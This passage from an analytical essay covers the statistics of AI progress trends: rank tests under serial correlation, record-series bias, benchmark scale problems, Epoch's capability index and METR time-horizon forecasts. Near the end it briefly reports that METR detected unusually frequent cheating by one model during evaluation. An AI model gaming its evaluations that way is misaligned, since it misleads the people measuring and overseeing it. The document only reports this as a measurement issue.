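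AI series probably have some serial correlation. One source is the noise in METR's human task times, which seems to inflate mainly the recent horizons. Another is the habit of plotting several versions of one model as separate points. Four versions with different settings provide much less information than four separately developed models.

### Corrections and what they need

The variance correction that Hamed and Rao proposed in 1998 keeps $S$ and enlarges its variance. The factor, as Yue and colleagues give it, is

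$$1 + \frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)(n-k-1)(n-k-2)\,r_k.$$

For six values, the variance correction factor simplifies to $1 + r_1 + 0.4r_2 + 0.1r_3$. If the rank correlations $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the six models were 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, the variance would rise by 34% and the approximate p-value would rise from 0.024 to 0.051. Quite mild dependence would therefore be enough to make the trend lose significance at the 5% level.

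Six values are too few to show whether the correlation is that high. Hamed and Rao advise using only the correlations that are significant, which with six values means roughly 0.8 or more, so the procedure would usually leave the p-value unchanged. In simulations by Yue and colleagues, it generally reduced false positives, but their rate remained far above 5% even with 20 or 50 values.

Prewhitening instead changes the data, replacing each value $y_t$ with $y_t - r\,y_{t-1}$, where $r$ is the estimated correlation between neighbouring values, before applying the ordinary test. Yue and colleagues found that this brought false positives back to about 5%. But it also changes a slope of $b$ to $b(1-r)$, and a real trend inflates the estimate of $r$ because neighbouring values on a rising line are similar. Prewhitening can therefore remove too much of a strong trend.

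Yue and colleagues proposed removing the trend first by subtracting the Theil–Sen line. The analyst then estimates and removes the serial correlation in what is left, adds the line back and runs the test. Blain (2015), in *The influence of nonlinear trends*, found that this version detected trends in serially correlated series about as often as the ordinary test did in uncorrelated ones. But adding the line back risks false positives, because it also restores any slope that arose by chance. Blain checked the significance of the slope separately, but every simulated series had a real trend, so the simulations do not measure false positives.

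A block bootstrap estimates how $S$ varies when the trend is absent but the short-range dependence remains. Tamang and colleagues used it for their 39-year temperature series. They set the block length to one more than the number of years over which the values were significantly correlated. They cut the series into overlapping blocks of that length, drew blocks at random with replacement, and joined them into a new series. This preserves the order within a block but destroys any long-run trend. After 3,000 repetitions, they counted a trend as significant if the original $S$ lay outside the middle 95% of the simulated values. With six models and blocks of two, there are only five blocks and 125 ways to draw three of them, which is too few to estimate convincingly how $S$ varies.

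Romano and Tirlea divide tau by an estimate of its standard error that allows for serial correlation, both for the original series and for every reordering of it. Their test is exact when the values are independent. When they are dependent, its error rate approaches the correct one as the series gets longer. Like the other corrections, the test must estimate the dependence from the series itself. For a handful of AI models, it is better to state how much serial correlation would overturn the result, as in the calculation above.

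### How often the test finds a real trend

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a trend that exists. Wang and colleagues estimated it for series with slopes between 0.001 and 0.1 noise standard deviations per step. The test detected about 40% of these trends in series of 50 values, 60% with 100, 80% with 200 and 98% with 400. They point out that these percentages depend heavily on the range of slopes chosen.

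The range suits river and weather data. Among 510 measured series of 55 values each, every significant trend was below 0.1 standard deviations per step. AI trends are far steeper. METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a standard error of roughly half a doubling, while the six-model line rises by an average of 1.3 doublings per release, or about 2.6 standard errors. Six AI models can therefore give a significant result, whereas a river series may need a century of data. The five models of 2025 rise by only about 1.2 standard errors per release, and with five points a single reversal is enough to keep the p-value above 5%.

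Wang and colleagues suggest raising the significance threshold from 5% to 10% so that fewer real trends go undetected. At 10%, the trend across the five models of 2025 would be significant, as would the trend across any four models in perfect order. An analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the p-value.

Serial correlation can raise or lower the test's power. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, it increased the share of significant results for a slope of 0.001 and reduced that share for a slope of 0.01. Serial correlation would have produced many of the extra detections at the smaller slope even without a trend, so they are not a real improvement.

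Power also depends on the shape of the trend. Blain simulated 10,000 series of 100 values for each of several curved and straight trends. When the mean rose by 60% over the series and the noise was uncorrelated, the ordinary test detected between 67.7% and 98.8% of trends, depending on the shape. Blain also cites a 2004 finding by Yue and Pilon that the total size of the change mattered more than its shape.

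The Mann–Kendall test is equally powerful for the accelerating and saturating series in the table above if the noise is independent and symmetric. Reversing the accelerating series in time and turning it upside down gives the saturating one and leaves $S$ unchanged. Blain's conclusion that upward convex trends raise the power and concave ones lower it therefore cannot be a general rule.

The result depends more on how many pairs have one value before the rise and one after it. In a series of 100 values, a jump at the midpoint separates 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, but the same jump just before the last ten values separates only 900. A sudden advance in the newest models is therefore among the hardest changes for the test to detect.

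### Series made of records

A frontier series keeps only the models that beat every earlier model when released, so each value is higher than all those before it. Tau is therefore always 1 and the p-value is always $2/n!$, even if AI has made no progress at all.

Suppose 100 models are released one after another, all equally capable, and their scores differ only through independent noise. The second model has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on, because each of the first $k$ models is equally likely to have the highest score so far. The expected number of records is

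$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100} \approx 5.2.$$

Five records are enough for a p-value of 0.017. The chance of getting at least five is about 62%, so the test's false positive rate is about 62% instead of the intended 5%. The rate rises with more releases, since the expected number of records keeps growing.

The corrections for serial correlation do not make the test useful here. They adjust the variance of $S$ or the data behind it, but in a frontier series $S$ depends only on the number of records, so it gives no other information about the scores. The same objection applies to a monthly chart of the best score to date, which can stay level but never fall.

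The original six models are not a pure frontier series, because Claude Opus 4 scored below o3. Deleting it would raise tau from 0.87 to 1. The p-value would remain exactly 1/60, since the series would also be shorter, but it would be meaningless, because the test is valid only if models that score below an earlier one had a chance to appear in the series.

The number of records can be a test statistic if the number of releases is known. With 100 equally capable models, the standard deviation of the record count is about 1.9, so 15 records would be very hard to attribute to noise. The test again assumes independent errors, and the analyst needs a full list of the evaluated models, including those that set no record.

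The Mann–Kendall test is suitable for a series whose members were chosen without regard to their scores. The series could be every model an organisation evaluated on a fixed set of tasks, each developer's main release each year, chosen by a rule written down in advance, or quarterly averages over all evaluated models. The analyst still has to consider serial correlation. Even a complete list of public releases may be a selected sample if developers hold back models that fail to beat their predecessors on internal tests.

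A slope fitted to a frontier series can still be useful for describing how fast the best available model improves, which is often what people want to know. But a rise in the series is not itself evidence of progress, and a rank test adds no such evidence.

### The best of several noisy scores

Choosing the highest score also makes the level too high. A model can come top because it is better or because its error happened to be favourable, so the winner's error is positive on average. For equally capable models with independent normal errors, statisticians can calculate the expected excess. The last column converts it to time horizons, assuming a standard error of half a doubling:

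| Number of models | Expected excess of the best score (standard errors) | Overstatement of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 70% |

The bias is smaller in practice because real models differ in ability, and when one is far ahead, luck has little influence on which scores highest. Errors that raise all the scores equally do not affect which model scores highest either, and METR's models can share such errors because they are tested on the same tasks.

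If the bias is constant throughout a series, it raises the whole line without changing its slope. It distorts the slope when the number of competing models changes. Suppose the best score came from two equally capable models at the start of a two-year period and from ten at the end. The bias would grow by 0.49 doublings, or 0.24 doublings a year, which is about a tenth of the six-model slope. Measuring recent models less precisely would have a similar effect, because the bias grows with measurement error.

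The same bias appears when a developer runs one model several times and publishes the best result. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points. The best of five runs would average about 56%. Publishing the mean of all the runs avoids the bias.

For a comparison between models, the remedy is to evaluate the winner again on new tasks and use only the new score. A model that won partly because the original tasks happened to suit it would keep that advantage if it repeated them.

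## Measurement scale: when a straight line means steady progress

A trend estimate can mislead even when every value in the series is correct, because a rate also depends on the scale of the axis. A straight line means equal differences in equal periods. This is steady progress in capability only if equal differences on the axis stand for equal amounts of capability. A scale with this property is an interval scale. Celsius is one, since the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the rise from 70 °C to 80 °C. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both rises by 1.8 and does not change their ratio. In general, an interval scale allows any change of the form $y \to my + c$ with $m > 0$, which multiplies every slope by the same $m$.

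Benchmark scores can be relied on, at most, to rank models. A model that answers 60% of a set of maths questions correctly is probably better at maths than one that answers 40%, but the difference in ability isn't necessarily twice the difference between models that score 40% and 30%. Lewis (2026) gives two extreme examples in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and raising it further might matter much less.

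If a slope needs an interval scale and the score only ranks models, a trend that looks "linear" or "accelerating" may reflect the choice of scale rather than how the models improved. For example, METR's time horizon rose by 56.5 minutes, or 4.1 doublings, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 106 minutes, or 0.58 doublings, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. The second increase is almost twice as large as the first in minutes but a seventh as large in doublings.

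The Mann–Kendall test gives the same result after any increasing transformation of the values, because it uses only their order. Least-squares and Theil–Sen slopes both change. Theil–Sen takes the median of the slopes between pairs of points, which depend on differences between values, and a transformation can stretch some differences and shrink others. The median of the values themselves would simply be transformed along with them. Theil–Sen's robustness to outliers therefore doesn't protect it from a poorly chosen scale.

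An analyst can make any strictly increasing series perfectly straight by replacing each value with the date on which the series reached it. The new series rises by one year per year. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the series alone whether progress is steady, and needs some outside reason to prefer one scale.

### A bounded score

Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a year, from −3 to 3, and the benchmark score is its logistic transform:

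$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The seven yearly scores are 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3%. Least squares gives a slope of 16.8 points a year and Theil–Sen gives 16.7. The least-squares line accounts for 98% of the variance, and the Mann–Kendall p-value is 0.0004. But the yearly gains range from 7 to 23 points, and extending this line gives a score of 117% for the following year.

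Capability rose at the same rate throughout, but the gains between the first four scores are 7, 15 and 23 points, and those between the last four are 23, 15 and 7. Someone who saw only the first four scores would therefore report an acceleration, and someone who saw only the last four would report a slowdown.

The logit transform, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$, is the inverse of the logistic function. It turns the seven scores back into the values −3 to 3, and both slopes become exactly one unit a year. It works this well because the example's scores come from a logistic curve, which real benchmark scores may not follow.

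### Floors, faulty questions and saturation

Even if the underlying curve is logistic, the logit goes wrong when a test has a floor above zero or a ceiling below 100%. On a test of four-option questions, the scores run from 25% to 100%. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys and a correct answer to them earns nothing, the scores run from 0 to 90%. The table applies the ordinary logit to the same steady rise in capability:

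| Year | Gain in raw score, sound test (points) | Logit gain, sound test | Logit gain, four-option guessing | Logit gain, 10% faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 23.1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The guessing floor makes progress appear to accelerate, and the faulty questions make it appear to slow down. An analyst can correct both distortions by subtracting the floor from the score and dividing by the distance from floor to ceiling before taking the logit. The floor follows from the format of the questions, but the ceiling is harder to find because someone has to check the answer keys.

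The logit also magnifies noise near the ends of the range. On a test of 100 independent questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.20 units at a score of 50% and 0.47 at 95.3%. Sampling error alone near the top therefore equals about half a year of progress in this example. A perfect score has no finite logit.

Many benchmarks are now in this region, or at least no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They define saturation as the loss of reliable discrimination among the top models, with scores near the highest level observed. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

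$$S_{\text{index}} = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The saturation index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of these were very high (0.9 or more).

The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the top five models score between 88% and 92%, this gives an index of 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, the index would be 0.0001, which counts as very low. In their own check, using the full number left only 18% of benchmarks in the same category but hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92),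 so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only eight benchmarks had private questions.

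Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. Saturation was more common among these, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of quality from that of age. A flat stretch on a saturated benchmark could mean that models have mastered the task, that the remaining questions are faulty, or that progress has paused. The index can be high even when scores are low, and a new kind of model may then make scores rise again.

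### How the capability index sets its scale

Epoch's index avoids floors and ceilings by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Its model for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, as Ho and colleagues define it, is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. A large $\alpha_b$ means that scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

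Overlapping results put models on one scale even when they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%, so A's capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B's is two units above it, a gap of three units. On the harder one, B scores 27% and a newer model, C, scores 88%, so C is three units above B and six above A.

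In practice the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. This sets only the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary on an interval scale.

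More importantly, the logistic curve determines which gains count as equal. Going from 50% to 73% on the curve takes the same increase in capability as going from 88% to 95%.

Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, under which scores rise in proportion to capability until they reach 0 or 100%. On that line, going from 50% to 73% takes more than three times as much added capability as going from 88% to 95%. The logistic and the clipped line fitted about equally well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.864 and 0.868 respectively, so the benchmark data do not show which score gains reflect equal gains in capability. Such data could in principle show this, as game results did in chess, where ratings moved from a normal to a logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But scores at the extremes of AI benchmarks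 are too noisy to distinguish the curves in this way.

The choice of curve matters less for the index than for a single benchmark. Most models have results on several tests, usually including some where they score in the middle of the range, where both curves are nearly straight. Lewis, who is critical of the index, accepts that a different curve would change details but leave the broad trend much the same.

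A deeper ambiguity remains whichever curve fits best. Define a new capability scale $c = e^{C}$ and a new difficulty scale $d = e^{D}$. The formula becomes

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big) = \frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha} + d^{\alpha}},$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. If $C$ rises by 0.55 a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier, $c$ grows by 73% a year. The progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and no benchmark result could favour either. When $\alpha$ is 1, $c$ is the kind of strength used in the Bradley–Terry model of contests, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning. It is hardly a contrived scale.

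### From the index to working time

The same relation connects the index to METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The result was

$$\text{horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

in minutes, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Single benchmarks generally did worse: the median $R^2$ was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data.

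Every 0.19 units of capability correspond to one doubling of the horizon, since $\ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.188$. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year is therefore 2.9 doublings a year, or one about every four months. A chart of the index that climbs in a straight line and a chart of horizons that curves sharply upward can describe the same progress. Here is the mapping applied to five of the six example models:

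| Model | Capability | Horizon from the mapping (min) | METR, January 2026 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 214 |

The comparison is rough, because the mapping predates METR's larger task suite and the models' settings may differ. Its predictions are close for the three OpenAI models but much too low for the two Claude models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so predictions based on a single measure of general capability are probably too low for Claude models.

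### The case against a vertical axis

In a post published on 4 August 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Gregory Lewis argues that none of the available measures puts AI capability on an interval scale. A score has to correspond to what the test measures, and that has to correspond to what people care about. Claims about order can hold when both relationships are approximate, but claims about differences need both to be close to exact. For example, running speed can be measured well and helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

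Lewis objects mainly to the index's assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own increasing curve, the data would determine only the order of capabilities, not the size of the gaps between them. Making the benchmarks equally steep would give a proper interval scale, but its units would be the log-odds of answering questions correctly, and skill at answering maths questions may not be proportional to skill at maths.

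People's impressions do not confirm the index's intervals either. In a version of the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, which makes the second jump about 1.6 times as large as the first. They acknowledge that many people found the first jump more impressive, and suggest that sparse early data or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may explain this. Lewis thinks the intervals reflect modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

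He objects to time horizons because their exponential growth may come from the human working times used to measure them. Studies of human test-takers find that working time grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to a person's ability. If so, an AI system whose ability rises steadily will show exponentially growing horizons. He also notes that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase larger than the entire earlier horizon. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would have added more capability than all previous progress in AI. This is a good argument against treating minutes as units of capability, but it doesn't count against using a logarithmic axis, on which the upgrade is 1.3 doublings.

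Lewis further suggests that benchmark design could have produced the acceleration that both series show in 2024. This would require a bend in the scale itself, at about the level that models had reached by then, and he proposes one for each series. A smooth change of scale could not produce the acceleration, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden bend by the same factor. A doubling of the slope therefore stays a doubling on any smooth scale.

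In the index, it would come from the many new maths, coding and multi-step reasoning benchmarks that appeared as developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These benchmarks may have weighted the common scale towards the skills in which the newest models improved most. As evidence, Lewis reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

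METR's suite combines very short software tasks, which make up the easiest quarter, with longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement in reliability would therefore raise scores faster once models reached the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that the total score starts to climb faster at about that point.

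He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The index's model estimates a separate slope for each benchmark so that steeper tests do not inflate the capability estimates. Steeper recent slopes could mean that the scale had tilted, but they would also appear if benchmarks had become more discriminating and the model had fitted them correctly. Old benchmarks may also look less steep because most of the models in the data score near their ceilings.

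The more direct test would be to fit the index separately to benchmarks from before and after 2024. Lewis did not try this because he expected the sparser data to hide any bend, real or not. Ho and colleagues refit the index 100 times after dropping random benchmarks, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But random selections keep roughly the same mix of old and new benchmarks, so these refits do not test Lewis's explanation. For now, his explanation is a plausible reason not to count the two series as independent confirmations of each other, but it does not show that the acceleration was an artefact.

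### What supports the existing scales

The best defence of the index is that it predicts results that were not used to construct it, most clearly METR's time horizons. Prediction alone cannot establish equal intervals, because the exponential scale $c$ predicts exactly as well as $C$. But METR measures the difficulty of its tasks in human working time, whereas the index's difficulty estimates come from the scores of AI models. The two agree along a nearly straight line, which gives the index's units a meaning independent of those scores. Between a few minutes and a few hours, equal steps on the index correspond to roughly equal ratios of human time.

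This agreement is weaker than it looks if both scales share a distortion. METR's curve is also logistic, and Lewis shows that the log horizon closely follows the plain share of tasks completed, where each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The shared logistic form could explain some of the agreement, but it could not by itself make the time humans need for a task match the task's difficulty for AI.

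Human working time also has a meaning independent of any theory of capability. It has a true zero, and two hours are twice one hour. A claim that the horizon doubled is about tasks and people, so it can be true whether or not capability doubled. Lewis replies that a task has no duration independent of who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's codebase. But he accepts that changing the people would mostly multiply all the times by a constant, which would leave the doubling time unchanged.

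Steady doublings in time horizon do not necessarily mean steady progress on other measures. Fithian's results suggest that doublings are not equal in difficulty, and they do not convert neatly into usefulness either. Lewis reports that as horizons grew from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats.

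One commenter on the post wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with its conclusion. Another argued that the index and the horizons express the same thing in different units, which Epoch's mapping largely supports. A third compared capability with temperature, where one can also ask whether a degree near absolute zero equals a degree at room temperature. Scientists settled on a temperature scale that worked in their models and kept checking it against results. On that view, a scale for AI capability needs to be useful for a stated prediction, and it hardly matters whether it is the true scale.

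Lewis would set a stricter standard. He grants that capability is closer to linear in the index than in, say, its 250th power, but he thinks rates and accelerations need a scale that is very nearly right. How close it must be depends on the claim. A long-run average rate can still be informative if the scale is somewhat distorted, but a finding that growth has gradually sped up by a fifth is not reliable on such a scale, because a mild and equally defensible transformation could remove the change.

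### Claims that need no interval scale

Some comparisons of speed hold on every increasing scale because they measure time rather than differences in score. If one developer's models reach a given score nine months after another's, the lag is nine months whether the axis shows raw scores, logits or hours. The same is true of the time two developers take to climb from one fixed level to another. These comparisons still require scores that rank the models reliably. The lag must also be calculated from the dates, because dividing a gap in index points by an annual slope gives a result that depends on the scale.

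*ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, another EA Forum post, recommends checking the units before reading a chart and tracking specific milestones instead of one overall number. Another option is to track economic quantities such as revenue, which Lewis considers the least bad summary because they are closer to what people care about. Money has a true zero and equal units, so its growth rate is well defined, but that doesn't make the rate any more likely to continue. One commenter pointed out that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would have it equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

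## What a linear slope reports when growth is curved

Even on a well-chosen scale, the rate of progress can change over time. The series then follows a curve, and the slope of a fitted line is an average of the rates along that curve. The rates in the latest months contribute very little to this average, although people tend to read the slope as the current rate.

### Which months count most

Suppose many models came out at even intervals. Let $u$ run from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and let $y(u)$ be a smooth curve through the values. The local rate $y'(u)$ is the slope of that curve at $u$. Evenly spread dates have a variance of 1/12, so the least-squares formula becomes

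$$b = 12\int_0^1 \left(u-\tfrac12\right)y(u)\,du = \int_0^1 6u(1-u)\,y'(u)\,du,$$

where the second form follows from integration by parts. The weights $6u(1-u)$ add up to 1. They peak at 1.5 in the middle of the period and fall to zero at both ends. The middle half of the period has 69% of the weight and the last tenth has 2.8%, because a change of rate near the end affects only the few models released after it.

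Unevenly spaced dates change the weights. For the six example models, 80% of the weight falls on the 713 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5% on the 109 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The slope of 2.39 doublings a year therefore mostly reflects growth in 2023 and 2024.

### A rate that changes steadily

The simplest curve is $y = a + bt + ct^2$ over a period from 0 to $T$. Its rate of change at time $t$ is $b + 2ct$, which reaches $b + 2cT$ at the end. If the dates are evenly spread, the least-squares slope is an average of these rates weighted symmetrically about the midpoint, so it equals the rate at the midpoint, $b + cT$.

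For Theil–Sen, the slope between two points on the curve is

$$\frac{y_j-y_i}{t_j-t_i} = b + c\,(t_i+t_j).$$

The sums $t_i+t_j$ are symmetric about $T$, so the median slope is also $b + cT$. The repeated-medians estimator gives the same slope. All three estimators miss the current rate by $cT$, which is half the total change in the rate over the period. A high breakdown point does not reduce this error, because the series contains no bad values.

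Suppose the growth of time horizons speeds up steadily from 2 to 4 doublings a year over three years. The fitted line then has a slope of 3:

| Years since start | Current rate (doublings a year) | True level (doublings) | Fitted line | True level minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.50 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.00 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 5.50 | −0.17 |
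| 3 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 8.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 (forecast) | 4.67 | 13.33 | 11.50 | +1.83 |

Suppose growth speeds up steadily from 2 to 4 doublings a year over three years. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the series has a slope of 3 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 122 days, but the actual doubling time at the end of the third year is 91 days. If growth keeps speeding up at the same pace, the line's forecast for one year later is about 1.8 doublings too low, a factor of 3.6. Even if growth stays at 4 doublings a year after the third year, the forecast is 1.5 doublings too low. If growth instead slows from 4 to 2 doublings a year over the three years, the slope is still 3, and the forecasts are too high.

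Curvature is visible in the residuals. When growth accelerates, the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, and the pattern is reversed when growth slows. The share of variance explained is much less informative, since here it is 99.3% even though the rate doubled.

### Estimating the current rate

The residuals in this example are at most half a doubling, which is about the standard error of a recent METR time-horizon estimate. With independent errors of that size, an analyst would need about 40 models spaced evenly over the three years to have an 80% chance of detecting the curvature at the 5% level.

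A quadratic fitted to the six example models gives a rate of 3.3 doublings a year when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, compared with 2.39 for the straight line. But the 95% interval for the quadratic estimate runs from 1.0 to 5.5, about five times as wide as the line's, so the data are compatible with acceleration, a constant rate or a slowdown.

The newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a particularly large effect on the estimated curvature, so whether the series appears to accelerate depends on how METR scores that model's cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Adding the lowest of METR's three horizon figures, 11.3 hours, to the six gives an almost constant growth rate, rising by only 0.06 doublings a year each year. With a horizon of 71 hours, the rate rises by 1.4 doublings a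 year each year, and with 270 hours it rises by 2.4.

A shorter window moves the midpoint closer to the present, but it makes the slope less precise. If models come out at a constant pace, halving the window halves the gap between the fitted slope and the current rate of a steadily accelerating series. It also multiplies the variance of the slope by eight, because the window contains half as many models, spread over half the time.

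Still, a long window can badly understate recent growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* contrasts growth of about 10 times a year in METR's January 2026 data with about 3 times a year before 2024. METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months equals 3.3 times a year, so it fits the older period much better than the recent one. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Growth had apparently not slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, again about 10 times a year. That figure is second-hand and comes from METR's new task suite.

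### Superexponential growth

Superexponential growth has a shrinking doubling time, so it curves upward even on a logarithmic axis. A quadratic with positive $c$ is a mild form, in which the horizon remains finite on every date. In a stronger form, each doubling takes a fixed fraction $d$ of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes 4 months and $d$ is 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into

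$$\frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months},$$

and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

The METR author who discussed the limits of time horizons finds one argument for superexponential growth convincing. An AI system that could do any task people can do would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point. The argument does not establish when, and it assumes that AI systems fail at long tasks because the tasks are hard. They may also fail because every extra hour is another chance to make a mistake that they cannot recover from. If the chance of such a mistake is the same every hour, the 50% horizon is finite, and halving the chance only doubles the horizon. An exponential fall in the error rate would then produce ordinary exponential growth in the horizon.

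Forecasts depend heavily on this choice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. The same METR author notes that changing this parameter can move the group's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

A single new result is weak evidence about the shape of growth. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's finding in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, because the curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. According to Naam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026. That is close to the curve, but METR had changed its task suite by then, and a faster exponential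 could also have reached that value.

### Four shapes that fit about equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much METR's data reveal about the shape of growth. METR estimates the horizons and then the trend, whereas the post fits everything at once. It uses an item-response model of the same form as the one behind the ECI, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty and a slope, where the ECI has these for each benchmark.

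METR's method assumes that tasks are equally hard if they take humans equally long. The reanalysis lets difficulty vary among such tasks, though on average it rises with the logarithm of human time. Ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line means that time horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic lets growth accelerate, a power law lets it accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off.

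The post compared the four with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a fitted model gives to results missing from the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the post treats the shapes as fitting equally well. Under the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right.)

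The forecasts diverge much more than the fits do. The table gives the mean date and the 95% credible interval for reaching each horizon at 50% success:

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
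| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures' work on automated coders. It is 1,500 times the one-month horizon, or about 10.6 doublings. The straight line takes 46 months to cover that distance and the quadratic takes 25, so the gap between their mean dates grows from 10 months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold. Each interval is conditional on its own curve shape, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to use.

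The data contain some information about curvature. The fitted power law bends upward, and the post concludes that, among power laws, there is no support for growth slower than exponential. Growth could still have a ceiling, since the saturating curve fits about as well. The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, but the data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date.

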